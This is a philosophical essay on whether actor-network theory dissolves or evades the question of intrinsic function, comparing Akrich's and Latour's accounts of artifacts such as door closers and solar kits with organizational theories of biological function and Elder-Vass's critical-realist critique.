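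An analyst who lists the mechanic as a member finds a chain that does not return to its start, while one who lists the contract finds a ring. This is the critics' point about redescription, and it applies more strongly here than to a cell. But the analyst cannot create the ring by describing it. In the building next door, an owner with no mortgage pays for an identical lift from her pension because her mother lives on the top floor. If that lift stopped, her mother would have to climb the stairs, but the owner would still have her building and could still pay the mechanic.

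## What is a machine's function in an actor-network?

Actor-network theorists study a machine's function by asking what people must do to use it, what work it takes over from them, and who and what else has to be in place for it to work. The two identical lifts both carry people between floors, which an engineer would call their function. One also keeps up the rents that pay a mortgage, and the other spares an old woman the stairs. Actor-network theorists don't treat carrying people as the real function and these other effects as circumstance.

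### The user the designer imagined

In *The De-Scription of Technical Objects*, a chapter of Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992), Akrich argues that designers always make guesses about users, such as what skills and motives they have, and build these guesses into the device. She calls the result a *script* because, like a film script, it sets out roles for people to play and a setting to play them in. For example, a two-handled hoe from Angola suits a woman carrying a child on her back. Real users may refuse the role or invent another, so a researcher has to keep comparing them with the user the designer had in mind.

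Akrich did this for a solar lighting kit that a French government agency sponsored for poorer countries. The agency wanted to promote new energy sources and help French makers of solar cells find a market. The kit consisted of a panel, a battery and a fluorescent lamp. Akrich had not thought about its plugs before she left Paris for Africa. There she found that installers had trouble fitting the kit to rooms of different sizes, because the wires came in fixed lengths with nonstandard plugs. Markets outside the capital did not stock the right tubes or the watertight batteries. The contractor forbade owners to call a local electrician, who would know alternating current but not direct current and might damage the kit by connecting it the wrong way round. He promised to come twice a year instead. The only switch was on the lamp, usually out of reach.

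The designers chose direct current to avoid needing a transformer, which would have used up a good part of the power, and short wires to waste less of it. They used non-standard plugs, sealed batteries and no separate switch to keep people from tampering. They wanted a kit that would work under all circumstances because they had to satisfy the agency that was paying and the government that would receive the gift, neither of which would be living with the lamps. In Akrich's phrase, the kit would "tolerate only a docile user".

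The kits also had a regulator that cut off the current when the battery ran low, because draining it shortens its life. The designers could have given users a meter and let them ration their own use, but didn't believe they would. In French Polynesia people found the cutoffs arbitrary, and they telephoned the electrician whenever one interrupted an evening's television. The electricians grew tired of this and wired a fuse alongside the regulator. Customers could then bypass the regulator at night, and the electrician came in the morning. The designers had assumed that users would accept the regulator's control, and the electricians altered the kit because users did not.

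The manufacturers and the users disagreed about whether the kits worked. The manufacturers blamed misuse, while the users or their representatives blamed the design. Akrich adds that the kit could be useful to the manufacturers without lighting anything, because they needed users mainly to justify asking the ministry of overseas development for support. In a note she describes a breakdown as the collapse of the relationship between an apparatus and its use. By that definition, a kit can break down even when all its components are sound.

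Her other main case, a generator in rural Senegal, shows why she distrusts the word "function". An administration buys small generators for village youth groups, which lend them to members or rent them to other villagers. Whoever uses the generator pays for the fuel. The fuel tank makes this arrangement easy because it separates the cost of buying the generator from the cost of running it, and shows how much each use has cost. A solar panel uses no fuel, so the group would have no such measure. Solar panels or a connection to the national grid would also supply current, but they would change the group's dealings with the rest of the village. Akrich warns that someone who considered only the generator's function for the youth group might overlook this difference.

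Akrich is right that the substitutes aren't equivalent, but it doesn't follow that everything that depends on the generator is part of its function. The makers presumably fitted a tank to hold fuel, not to help villagers keep accounts. Earning rental income is more plausibly part of the generator's function, because some of that income goes to the youth group's funds, which may well help explain why the group keeps the machine.

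### The door at La Villette

In *Mixing Humans with Non-Humans* (1988), which he expanded into *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, Latour explains an automatic door closer by starting with a bare wall and adding one part at a time. The door was in La Halle aux Cuirs, a Paris building that housed a center for the history of science and technology.

To find out what a nonhuman does, Latour imagines what people or other things would have to do if it were not there. This substitution, he writes, "exactly sizes up the role, or function" of the thing. He gives the example of a door hinge. People need a wall to keep out cold and noise, and a hole in it to get in. Without hinges, they would have to knock through the wall at each visit and brick it up again behind them, but with hinges they only have to push the door. Latour says the carpenter has *delegated* the heavier work to the hinge.

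Hinges don't close the door when people forget to. The center could try to train every visitor, or it could hire a porter and train only him. But a porter is paid all day to save other people a small push, and after two months of perfect attendance he may still fall asleep the next day. Hinges take work to install but then need only a little oil, whereas someone has to supervise the porter for as long as he has the job.

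A strong spring can replace the porter, but it slams the door. People who know the building pass through quickly and keep their distance from one another, while strangers get bloody noses. Latour uses *prescription* for the behavior that a device imposes on people in return for its work. A hydraulic piston softens the slam by storing energy from each person who opens the door and releasing it slowly, so each person must push hard enough to supply that energy. Latour's small nephews and his grandmother could not get in without help, and the door was awkward for furniture movers and others with full hands. People cope by blocking the door closer's arm or wedging the door.

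One freezing February day the door closer was out of order, and someone had posted a notice, "The Groom Is On Strike, For God's Sake, Keep The Door Closed". ("Groom" is a French trademark for door closers.) Visitors had to close the door themselves, and when Latour passed, it was open. He defends the notice as an exact description, since the closer had replaced a porter and then stopped doing the porter's job. But the notice is a joke because a striking porter wants something that his employer can grant to end the strike, while the closer only needed repair, and Latour doesn't discuss this difference.

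Latour's rule for finding a thing's function picks out only some of its effects. The door closer keeps the heat in, and it also keeps his grandmother out. If someone removed it, people would have to shut the door themselves, but nobody would have to hold it shut against grandmothers, so only the first effect is the closer's function under the rule. The two effects differ in this way only because of the words "have to". People have to shut the door if somebody wants the building warm, but in a heat wave they might prop it open all day. The function that the rule assigns to the closer therefore depends on the occupants' purpose.

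The device does only part of the job, even with a willing occupant. Latour describes a key once common in Berlin, which has a bit at each end. A tenant who has unlocked the street door cannot pull the key out. She has to push it through to the other side and lock the door behind her to get it back. Tenants had ignored requests to lock the door, and the locksmiths' key made locking it hard to avoid. But a tenant can still turn the key while the door is ajar, and the bolt then keeps the door from closing, so anyone can walk in. Latour concludes that any artifact can be misused, because each is only part of a longer *program of action*, the series of steps by which somebody pursues a goal.

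### The gunman and the airline

In three lectures, Latour took up the larger question of how devices affect people's goals. He shortened the lectures into *On Technical Mediation* (1994), then reworked that paper as *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of his book *Pandora's Hope* (1999). In the chapter, he gives four meanings of *mediation*, the part that techniques play in an action.

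In the first, which Latour calls interference, two agents come together and their goals change. An angry man wants revenge but is not strong enough to take it, so he picks up a gun. Campaigners against unrestricted sales say that guns kill people, and the National Rifle Association (NRA), the American gun owners' lobby, replies that people do. In the NRA's version, the man keeps his goal and the gun only makes him quicker, while in the campaigners' version he takes on a goal that came with the gun. Latour admits that he has caricatured both sides. He thinks it is more common for a man who meant only to injure to find, with a gun in his hand, that he wants to kill. The gun has changed too, because it is now in the man's hand instead of a drawer. Latour says that neither people nor guns kill, and that the various actants must share responsibility for the act.

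"Responsibility" here can mean either causal contribution or blame. Investigators and a court can both accept that the man would not have killed without the gun, and the court can still try only the man. Latour's case supports dividing the explanation of the killing between the man and the gun, but he gives no argument for dividing the blame.

The second meaning is composition. In Latour's example, a chimpanzee that cannot reach a banana picks up a stick, finds it too blunt, and sharpens it before trying again. Latour insists that the chimpanzee and the stick together reach the banana. He says the same of people, and holds that action belongs to the whole set of associated actants.

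The third is *blackboxing*, in which a smoothly running arrangement hides what it consists of, as Law's television does until it breaks down. Latour adds that this makes actants hard to count. An overhead projector counts as no actants while the lecture goes well, as one when it fails, and as many once repairers start working on its lens and bulb.

Latour's fourth meaning of mediation is delegation, which he had described with the example of a door, but here he pays more attention to the change of material. A university wants drivers to slow down to protect its students, so its engineers lay a concrete speed bump. Drivers now slow down to protect their suspension instead. The bump still affects every car long after the engineers have left.

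Latour allows nonhumans to have goals, "or functions, as engineers prefer to say", so a thing's function can change with the people and things it is combined with, as the gunman's goal did. He concludes that purposeful action is a property of institutions, and that neither objects nor humans have it by themselves. He writes that "Boeing 747s do not fly, airlines fly." Likewise, apart from each other, a gun is a piece of matter and a gunner is a human being but not a soldier.

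Latour's claim that airlines fly and 747s do not is true in one sense of "fly" and false in another. If an airline goes bankrupt while one of its planes is over the Atlantic, the plane stays in the air, because that takes engines, fuel and a crew, not a solvent company. But the scheduled 10:40 flight to São Paulo, with its tickets, airport slot and maintenance schedule, does need an airline. Latour's view is stronger on the question of what the plane is for. A 747 in desert storage may be airworthy, but it is not for carrying anybody until someone puts it back into service.

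His claim about human beings is much harder to accept. The gunman's story begins with an angry man who wants revenge before he has the gun. Latour says it makes no difference which of the two agents comes first, but a story that began with a gun in a drawer would have no frustrated wish to start it. Pickering had made a similar complaint about Latour's earlier work, and the gunman example doesn't resolve it. An institution may well determine which purposes a person can carry out, and even which ones occur to him, but it doesn't follow that only institutions have purposes.

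Institutions can also fail to settle on a purpose. Latour (1993) describes Aramis, a planned system of small automated rail cars for Paris. The groups involved tried to build some twenty different versions of it at the same time. They could not agree on what service it should provide because the technical difficulties were so great that nobody's interest lasted long enough to overcome them. Since its backers never settled on a function for Aramis, it would be misleading to say that it failed to perform one.

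### Artifacts in the organizational account

On the organizational account, the door closer's function is extrinsic, like the cellar pump's, because nothing in the closer makes or repairs its spring and piston. But an artifact can meet the three conditions that Mossio and colleagues set for a function if it becomes part of how its user stays alive. A woman on a remote coast, for example, might knot her own fishing net and mend it after every trip. The net catches fish, she eats them, and the food keeps her fit to mend the net. The net meets the condition of contribution because it helps to maintain her, and the condition of production because she makes and repairs it. It meets the condition of differentiation because her organs and other tools help to maintain her in other ways. The net therefore has a function within a self-maintaining system, much as her hands do. Strictly, this function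 is intrinsic only to the system made up of the woman and her net. The net by itself, like the door closer, has no intrinsic function.

A cardiac pacemaker is a harder case. It sets the rhythm of a patient's heart, and he might die without it, so it contributes as much as many organs do. But his body doesn't make or repair it, and a surgeon has to replace the unit when the battery runs down. If the conditions are applied strictly, the pacemaker is like oxygen, useful to him but not functional in him, even though it does a job his own tissue used to do. The theorist can soften this result by saying that the patient maintains the pacemaker indirectly, because he has to be alive to go to the surgeon. But then the theorist would have to say how many steps an indirect route can have, as with the landlady's lift.

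The comparison at least shows that being inside the body doesn't settle whether something has a function in the organizational sense, since the net in the boat is a better candidate than the pacemaker in the chest.

### What the two descriptions share

Suppose someone unscrews the working door closer at La Villette and puts it on a shelf in a scrapyard. An engineer who had never seen a door could describe its spring and piston completely without learning that they were meant to keep a building warm. Latour would say that the closer has lost the door, the hinges and the visitors whose pushing worked it. An organizational theorist would say that nobody now wants anything from it. On both accounts, the closer no longer has the function of closing doors, although its mechanism is unchanged.

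The two accounts also explain faults in similar ways. Akrich treats a breakdown as a broken relationship between a device and its use, and organizational theorists hold that an artifact is defective only by somebody's standard. Neither account locates that standard in the device itself. They agree partly because Latour, as his rule shows, can't say what the closer does without an occupant who wants the door shut.

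Actor-network theory is more helpful than organizational closure for understanding the solar kit. An extrinsic function depends on the purposes of "a designer or user", but the kit's designers, the ministry and the families wanted different things. The organizational definition gives no way to choose among their purposes, and it wasn't meant to. Akrich shows what each party wanted and how those wishes shaped parts such as the plug or fuse. Saying only that the kit's function is to give light would not explain why the switch was out of reach.

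The organizational account does better on whether an actor has purposes of its own before it joins a network. For Latour, the gunner and the gun both get their goals from their associations with other actors. Suppose that an army abandons a gunner on an island. He is no longer a soldier, as Latour says, but he still gets hungry, with or without an institution. If he still has the gun, he will probably start hunting with it. The gun then has a new function, which an organizational theorist would trace to the man's need to eat. Latour could reply that the man still relies on the factory that made the cartridges, and that he will have to find food another way when they run out.

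## Does actor-network theory dissolve the question of intrinsic function or evade it?

An analyst who traces a door closer's connections to visitors, carpenters and the heating bill learns a great deal about what the closer does in its building. She doesn't learn whether the closer, or the heart of the visitor pushing the door, has a function regardless of what anyone else wants from it. Her account dissolves that question if it shows that nobody needs to ask it; otherwise, it evades the question.

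### Two ways to stop asking

To *dissolve* a question is to show that it rests on a false assumption. For example, someone who asks where a candle flame goes when it goes out assumes that the flame is a thing that could be somewhere else. An explanation of burning dissolves the question by showing that the flame was a process, which has stopped.

Suppose instead that someone asks whether a drug lowers blood pressure and is told the history of who paid for the trials. The history may be true and worth knowing, but the drug still either lowers blood pressure or doesn't. To *evade* a question is to leave it open and change the subject. This needn't be dishonest, since a historian of medicine may have good reasons to study the funding instead. It becomes a mistake when she, or someone who quotes her, takes the history for an answer about the drug.

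Anyone who asks for a thing's intrinsic function assumes that some things have functions regardless of what outside users want from them. To dissolve the question, actor-network theorists must show that nothing has such a function. They must show this for hearts as well as pumps, because organizational theorists already agree that pumps have no intrinsic function but hold that hearts do.

### An argument that no function is intrinsic

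Actor-network theorists have written mostly about agents, machines and scientific facts, so a reader has to assemble their case about function from what they say on those subjects. It might run as follows:

1. An entity has its powers only through its relations with other entities.
2. An organism is such an entity, an assembly of linked parts that also depends on its surroundings.
3. The relations that sustain an organism are of the same kind as those that sustain a machine.
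4. Therefore no function is intrinsic, and a heart differs from a pump only in degree, for example in how many relations hold it in place and how long they last.

The school's writings support each premise. *Working with Substance* attributes to it the view that entities have no inherent qualities. In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, Latour writes that "essence is existence and existence is action", and defines the gunman by what he holds and the associations he enters when he uses it. Law holds that what counts as a person is an effect of a network, and that no agent is ever "complete, autonomous, and final". He compares a sick body to a broken television. Healthy people notice little of how their bodies work, but illness turns the body into a complex network of processes and treatments, especially for the physician. For the third premise, Stalder reports the school's view that a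 major institution, a single person and a door opener do not differ in structure, but mainly in the size of the network each can bring into place.

Organizational theorists accept the second premise and even insist on it, since closure is itself a set of relations. Whether the first is true depends on which relations count. Stalder's example is a coin, which can buy a pack of cigarettes because a national economy backs it. If the government falls, the coin may buy nothing, but it still melts at the same temperature, because that depends on how its own atoms are bonded. If relations among a thing's own parts count, the premise is plausible but compatible with intrinsic function, which in this debate never meant function without relations. The heart's power to pump comes from the arrangement of its muscle fibers, and its function comes from its relation to the body.

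The third premise is the weakest. Even if relations sustain everything, they may not all do so in the same way. A heart and a pair of lungs keep each other going, and if either stops for long, both die. A householder keeps a pump going, but if the pump seizes, she survives and can bail out the cellar with a bucket. We can check the difference by removing one party and observing what happens to the other. Adding ten householders or extending the service contract would not give the pump any part in keeping them alive, so the difference does not lie in how many relations there are or how long they last.

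An actor-network theorist can point to cases between organisms and machines. Law mentions people kept alive by intensive care technology, and says that his approach might sharpen the ethical questions about them. A ventilator does the work of the patient's diaphragm, and nurses and a power supply keep him going much as the householder keeps the pump going. Organizational theorists can't dismiss the comparison, since Montévil and Mossio allow that a tendency to closure comes in degrees. But when the patient recovers, his body takes over more of its own upkeep each day, until the nurses can switch the ventilator off. The degrees are degrees of self-maintenance, and a pump doesn't start maintaining itself when its owner goes away.

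Generalized symmetry does not support the third premise, because it is a rule about vocabulary. If an analyst decides beforehand to describe hearts and pumps in the same words, the descriptions will match, but the match is not evidence about hearts. Law's own rule against assuming what one should be finding out requires investigating whether the relations inside a body resemble those around a pump.

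Some philosophers of biology openly dissolve one question about function, which is how an effect can explain its own cause. They define a part's function as its contribution to some capacity of the whole, and don't claim that the function explains why the part exists. Mossio and colleagues object that this definition is too broad.

Some defenders accept that consequence knowingly. Carl Craver says that background assumptions from outside the theory settle which capacity matters. Paul Davies argues that a theory of function needn't separate proper functions from accidental contributions, and Christopher Boorse calls the line between them inevitably vague. An actor-network theorist could similarly deny that any part of an organism is supposed to do anything. This would be a real attempt to dissolve the question, but it would rest on a denial of biological norms. She would have to defend that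 denial, and it doesn't require actor-network theory.

### Failure, interests and the Air Force

Critics who think actor-network theorists evade the question can start with the theory's account of failure. Callon's larvae upset the researchers' plan, and Akrich's solar kits broke down when they no longer suited their users. In both cases, something fails because it does not do what another actor expects.

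Law compares the sick body with a broken television to explain why people sometimes notice a network and sometimes don't. The comparison explains how illness changes people's view of a body, but not what makes it illness. A physiologist who puts a healthy athlete on a treadmill also sees a complex network of processes, so noticing the network doesn't mean that something is wrong with the body.

Law's notion of resistance looks more promising. He writes that the pieces of any order are liable to break down or to "make off on their own", so perhaps a part fails when it makes off. A tumor cell and an escaping prisoner both do that, but the prisoner breaches an order that the warden imposes, and the warden could decide to let him go, whereas nobody imposed the bodily order that the tumor cell breaches. Anyone who says that a body has an order of its own, which its parts can breach, already accepts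 much of what organizational theorists say.

Actor-network theorists leave a similar gap when they write about interests. Callon shows in detail how the scallop researchers tried to redefine what the fishermen wanted, but the researchers could do so only because the fishermen already wanted something. Stalder says the school has paid little attention to why an actor acts and takes the acting actor as given. He quotes Law and Callon's remark that networks develop "deliberately or otherwise".

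Stalder's paper contains a partial answer. Every member of a network, he writes, has an interest in stabilizing it, because none of them would exist in that form without it. The phrase "in that form" covers two different cases. A coin that the state withdraws from circulation stops being money, but the metal disc can last for centuries, whereas no bacterium remains once its internal network of reactions is lost. If an interest in stability comes from having something to lose, the bacterium has one in a sense that the disc does not, yet Stalder's rule applies equally to both.

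Latour (1999) gives a bolder answer in *On recalling ANT*, arguing that actors get their intentionality, subjectivity and morality from what circulates through networks. He says people "subscribe" to these much as they subscribe to cable television and sewers, and whoever hooks up is partially provided with consciousness. This is plausible for many wants. A student learns to want a bubble chamber by joining a physics department. But the department's lecture room contains chairs as well as students, and only the students acquire wants. What a subscriber receives depends on the network, but the capacity to subscribe doesn't seem to, or at least Latour doesn't show that it does.

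The critics' third complaint concerns where Latour locates purpose. He attributes purposeful action to institutions, so a B-52 bomber needs no purpose of its own. But the U.S. Air Force then needs a purpose, and we can ask where it comes from. Congress and the generals may supply it, in which case the Air Force's purposes are as borrowed as the bomber's. Or the Air Force may have purposes of its own because it maintains itself by recruiting, training and securing its budget. That is an organizational answer, and a theorist would have to check whether those activities really maintain one another. Or its purposes may come from a wider network, in which case the same question arises about that network. None of these options is absurd, but moving purpose from the machine to the institution doesn't establish which is right.

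Latour also uses the word "function" without explaining it. He describes a working overhead projector as "completely determined by its function". When it breaks down and the repairers open it, he gives each part a role, a function and "relatively independent goals". That is enough for counting actors, but it doesn't explain why the lens has a function and the dust on it doesn't.

### Why powers are not yet functions

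The sociologist Dave Elder-Vass has made the most sustained criticism of the relational premise. He is a critical realist, and follows the philosopher Roy Bhaskar in holding that things have causal powers whether or not anyone observes those powers and whether or not they are being used. *Searching for realism, structure, and agency in Actor Network Theory* (Elder-Vass, 2008) traces each power to the structure of the thing that has it, meaning its parts and the relations among them. A cell can do things that its molecules could not do unless they were organized into that sort of cell, so these are powers of the cell.

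On this view Callon chose the wrong kind of symmetry. Scallops have the power to attach themselves to collectors, and motors have the power to drive vehicles in certain conditions, but neither can negotiate, because neither has the structure that negotiating requires. Elder-Vass would treat people and things alike by asking which structure gives each its powers, and then describe them in the different words that the answers call for. He admits in a note that the English translation of Callon may be unreliable, and that "interactions" might be closer than "negotiations". Callon's own warnings against reading motives into scallops further weaken the objection to his wording. But the question about structure remains whichever word is used. Elder-Vass adds that Latour demands an account of how social structures come about while largely taking human agency for granted.

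In *Disassembling actor-network theory*, Elder-Vass (2015) interprets Latour's claim that ferments did not exist "before Pasteur made them up". He takes Latour's basic items to be *assemblages*, temporary bundles of connections that include both a thing and what people say about it. When Louis Pasteur explained the gray substance in his flasks, the words about it changed, so the assemblage changed, and in that sense something new existed. On this reading, Latour is not claiming that thinking creates microbes.

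Elder-Vass argues that Latour gets into trouble however he develops this:

- If every assemblage includes human talk, then nothing exists unless people refer to it. That puts human beings back at the center, which symmetry was meant to prevent.
- If people can only know the world through such assemblages, though other things may exist, Latour has returned to the philosophy of Immanuel Kant, which he attacks.
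- If some assemblages include no human talk, then ferments existed before Pasteur, and Latour loses his most distinctive claim.

The argument matters for function because a heart can fail unobserved. According to Elder-Vass, Latour also held that we could not say that Ramses II died of tuberculosis, since nobody in ancient Egypt had discovered the disease. If that is a claim about what was happening in the pharaoh's lungs, then whether an organ was failing depends on what physicians later discovered. Latour has since wavered. In a published discussion, he said of the claim that microbes did not exist before Pasteur, "if you take it as ..."

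Elder-Vass's criticism is effective against the claim that things have powers only through their outside connections, but it does much less to show that hearts have intrinsic functions. He gives the example of a laser pointer, which has the power to project a spot of light because of how its battery, switch and laser are arranged. The pointer can also roll off a desk because of its shape. Its structure explains both powers equally well and doesn't show that the pointer is for projecting light. In the same way, a heart's structure explains both its pumping and its sound, and doesn't show which is its function.

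Failure raises the same difficulty. A weak heart lacks a power that other hearts have, but a small motor also lacks a power that large motors have, and nobody calls it defective. Elder-Vass says that people are different from other things because of their structure, and that "we could say the same of laser pointers or yeasts". He treats the two alike here, although only yeast is alive. An organizational theorist who uses his argument against Latour still has to add an account of self-maintenance.

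### A method that never undertook to answer

Latour offers a way out of the dispute in *On recalling ANT*, where he writes that actor-network theory is "a method and not a theory". In his account, it was always a crude method for learning from actors without imposing on them a definition of what they can do. Words such as "association" and "translation" are deliberately poor, so that no one will mistake them for an explanation that could replace the actors' own. He compares the method to perspective drawing, which does not determine whether someone draws cubes or circles.

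On this reading, actor-network theorists never took up the question of intrinsic function, so they neither dissolve it nor evade it. Latour likewise says they bypassed the debate between agency and social structure. A researcher studying a cardiology ward would record the physicians' belief that hearts are for pumping, what they do when a heart pumps badly, and how they persuade an insurer to pay.

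Reading actor-network theory as a method for following actors creates a problem for people who cite it against intrinsic function. Suppose a philosopher of technology writes that actor-network theorists have shown that functions are always relational, and that biologists are therefore wrong to distinguish hearts from pumps. On this reading, the biologists are among the actors to be followed, and Latour says that social scientists don't know what actors do and must learn from them how and why they do it. The philosopher has instead replaced the biologists' account of what exists with her own, which Latour's method was meant to prevent. She can report that other people disagree with the biologists, but she can't use the method to decide who is right.

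The method can still bear on claims about function in a more limited way. Elder-Vass describes an argument by Latour and his fellow sociologist Steve Woolgar about how scientists come to state facts. A new claim carries what they call *modalities*, such as who made it and on the basis of which experiment, and colleagues drop these as they accept it. In 1628 the physician William Harvey claimed, on the evidence of his experiments, that the heart drives blood round the body, and a modern textbook states this without mentioning him or the experiments. A researcher who restores the modalities of a claim about function may show that the evidence for it was thin. But as Elder-Vass points out, a statement that has lost its modalities can still be true, as Harvey's is.

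Latour does not stick to the modest reading either. A few pages after calling actor-network theory a method, he writes that subjectivity is no more a property of human beings than being an outside reality is a property of nature. This is a claim about human beings, and someone who thinks subjectivity belongs to living bodies can dispute it. He concedes in the same paper that the school's vocabulary has sometimes got in the way of letting actors speak for themselves, and he later changed his position again by distinguishing several ways of existing. Elder-Vass rejects the method reading and thinks that if Latour meant only that scientists' concepts have complicated origins, the originality of the project "disappears in smoke". That overstates the loss, since Akrich's study of the solar kit would be just as good if nobody had ever made a claim about what exists. But the criticism is fair when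 applied to those who want the radical conclusion without defending it.

### A failing heart

Suppose a woman lives alone and her heart is weakening, but she has no diagnosis. She gets out of breath on the stairs, blames her age, and moves her bed to the ground floor. Nobody expects anything in particular of her heart, and she has adjusted to what it can do.

If the argument for dissolving the question were sound, her heart would simply have entered a new network, one with a bed downstairs and no stairs. That description is accurate, but it leaves out why the change is for the worse. Even with the bed moved, her kidneys receive less blood and respond by retaining salt and water. The extra fluid swells her ankles, collects in her lungs and makes her heart work harder.

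An actor-network theorist's best reply is to treat the kidneys as actors with expectations of their own, as Callon has already done with larvae. The heart then fails because it does not do what the kidneys, lungs and brain require of it. But kidneys can "expect" blood only in the sense that they deteriorate without it, and the heart in turn deteriorates without them. A theorist who explains "expect" this way has described closure. She has also distinguished the heart from the cellar pump, which has no ability to repair itself that the cellar's deterioration could harm.

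If we read actor-network theory as a method, we can't use it to describe the woman until somebody investigates her. The ethnographer Annemarie Mol, whom Elder-Vass quotes by way of Law, studied atherosclerosis, the furring of the arteries, and argued that the condition does not exist until a doctor diagnoses it. She added that this doesn't mean the doctor brings the patient's disease into being. A charitable reader can take her to be writing about the condition as the hospital handles it, through charts, scans and operations, and that process does begin with a diagnosis. Elder-Vass replies that the arteries are furred or not before anyone looks. Both claims can be true, but only Elder-Vass's is about what is happening to the woman.

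The case supports the critics who say that actor-network theorists do not dissolve the question. But the organizational theorists still have a difficulty with standards, because her heart contributes something to her upkeep and they must say how much is enough.

### A closer that nobody wants mended

An archive has a hydraulic closer on its reading-room door. The staff push trolleys of boxes through the door all day, and it shuts on the trolleys. When the closer's seal leaks, the piston stops working and the door stays open. The staff are delighted and tell nobody. The landlord, who pays for the heating, would want the closer repaired if he knew.

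Here actor-network theorists do dissolve a question. Someone who asks whether the closer is *really* broken assumes that there is one standard, but there are two, the landlord's and the staff's, and the closer has none of its own. An engineer can add that the seal leaks and that the closer has lost a power it had the day before, which Elder-Vass would count as a fact about its structure. But she can't conclude from the leak that the closer is defective without asking what somebody wants. If the landlord sells the building to the staff, and they leave the door open for good, the closer is no longer defective by anybody's standard, although the seal still leaks.

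Organizational theorists reach the same conclusion by calling the door closer's function extrinsic, but, as with the solar kit, they have little to add once users disagree. An actor-network theorist would ask who can call the repairman, whether the lease mentions the door, and how long the staff can keep the landlord out of the reading room, because these facts will decide whether the closer gets repaired.

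The closer's function depends on what the landlord and the staff want from it, but a heart's function does not depend on what its owner wants. A man near the end of a long illness may refuse another operation and want his heart to stop. His wishes matter more than anyone else's to what his doctors should do, but they do not make his heart healthy. If its function depended on what he wanted from it, his heart would have stopped failing when he decided he was ready to die.

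### A closer on the wall of a museum

Suppose a museum of technology acquires an old closer of the same model. The curators drain the oil so it won't leak and stain the case, then fix the closer to a board beside a label. It can no longer close anything. Nobody would report it as out of order, though they might if it began to rust.

Tracing connections is the natural way to explain the closer's change of function. It has moved from a network of doors and drafts to one of labels, insurance and school visits, and its function is now to show people how closers worked. The curators' purposes explain what would count as damage to it. Like a closer in a scrapyard, it no longer has the function of shutting a door. A new seal and fresh oil would restore its ability to close doors, but it would not regain that function unless somebody also put it back on a door.

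A human heart in a jar on the next shelf is in much the same position. It too has a label, and its function is to teach anatomy. It no longer keeps a body alive, and no body renews its cells. Organizational theorists can accept the comparison, since on their account the heart had its intrinsic function only as part of a living organization. But the comparison does show that intrinsic functions are easier to lose than the word "intrinsic" suggests. Pumping is not fixed in the organ the way a melting point is fixed in the metal of a coin, and an actor-network theorist is right to say so.

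### What each side has to concede

Actor-network theorists have to concede that describing things in the same vocabulary is not evidence that they have the same nature. To deny that hearts have intrinsic functions, they must also defend the claim that all sustaining relations are alike, and account for the undiagnosed woman without relying on what people expect of her heart. If they say only that her organs depend on one another for their upkeep, they have accepted what organizational theorists mean by closure, even if they dislike the word "intrinsic". If they instead use actor-network theory only as a method, they can go on studying hospitals and door closers as before. But then neither they nor anyone who relies on their authority has an objection to a biologist who says that hearts have functions of their own.

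Organizational theorists have to concede that no organ has its function on its own. They should also admit that calling a machine's function extrinsic only begins to explain it when the people around the machine want different things, as in the archive. Elder-Vass's realism doesn't fill either gap, because it attributes powers to both hearts and door closers but doesn't attribute functions to them.

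Organizational theorists also face a harder case. A transplant team removes a heart from a dead donor, packs it in ice and drives it to another hospital. For those few hours the heart belongs to no living body, and nothing in the box renews it. The surgeons preserve it because they want it to pump, much as the householder maintains her pump because she wants a dry cellar. An organizational theorist can say that the heart still has the function of hearts in general, or that its function has lapsed and will return once it is circulating the recipient's blood. On the second view, the heart's only function during the drive is the one the surgeons give it.

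## Did Latour come to treat living things differently from machines?

In the 1990s Latour held that institutions have purposes and that people and objects on their own do not. In *Facing Gaia* (English translation 2017), he wrote that each agent modifies its surroundings "for its own purposes", and so makes its own survival slightly less improbable (quoted in Clarke 2019, *Margulis, Autopoiesis, Gaia*). A speed bump does not modify its surroundings for purposes of its own. In a plainer line from the same book, Latour calls the human capacity to rearrange one's surroundings "a general property of living things" (quoted in Žukauskaitė 2020, *Gaia Theory*).

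The chemist James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis used the name Gaia for life on Earth together with the air, water and soil that life keeps habitable. In *Gaia as a Problem of Social Theory* (2022), Latour says that Gaia attracted him as the solution to a problem of social theory rather than as a question of natural science. With Gaia, he also had to deal with the idea of self-production, which he had hardly discussed when writing about doors and guns.

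### How a mountain and a mule persist

Latour, in *An Inquiry into Modes of Existence* (2013), had already sorted beings by how they stay in existence. He lists fifteen *modes of existence*, among them law, religion, politics and technology, each with its own way of succeeding and failing. The actor-network becomes one of these modes. Researchers still use it to trace connections, but they need a further mode to specify the kind of connection. Tummons, in *Ontological pluralism, modes of existence, and actor-network theory*, quotes Latour's 2014 explanation that a single concept linking all entities, such as actor-network theory's "association", has a "powerful but short-lived effect" because everything turns out to be different in the same way. Critics of generalized symmetry, the rule that humans and nonhumans should be described in the same vocabulary, had been making a similar complaint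 for twenty years.

In *Biography of an inquiry*, Latour dates the project to before his work on actor-network theory, so he did not present it as a late correction. Maniglier, in *A metaphysical turn?*, points out that Latour tells his readers at the start that he will examine modes of being, not manners of speaking. Latour therefore can't defend these distinctions as he sometimes defended the symmetrical vocabulary, by saying that they commit nobody to a view about what exists.

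Two of the modes bear on hearts and pumps. *Beings of reproduction* must continue themselves from one moment to the next, and they succeed if they go on and fail if they disappear. *'I am what I am attached to'*, a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes them as beings that persist along reproductive lines. They include mountains as well as animals and plants, and one of Latour's main examples is Mont Aiguille, a mountain south of Grenoble. Tummons explains that the mountain is a being of reproduction, while hikers' maps of it belong to another mode, reference. Within the mode of reproduction, Latour separates *lines of force*, such as stones, which last by carrying on much as they are, from *lineages*, the living things, which last only through successors.

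Latour's mode of reproduction repairs one weakness in his earlier work. In a section heading of *An Inquiry into Modes of Existence*, he states that things persist without passing through chains of reference. Mont Aiguille exists whether or not anybody maps it. By the same reasoning, a woman's heart can be weakening before any physician examines her. Latour's earlier remarks on Ramses II and tuberculosis had made this hard to say.

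The mode of reproduction helps much less in explaining what a heart is for. A mule is normally sterile, yet organizational theorists say its heart has a function because its heart and lungs keep each other going. Latour could answer that "reproduction" covers lasting from one day to the next as well as having offspring, so the mule reproduces itself every day. But the mountain also reproduces itself in that sense, so he would still have to say what the mule does to stay in existence that the mountain doesn't. That means describing how the mule's parts renew one another.

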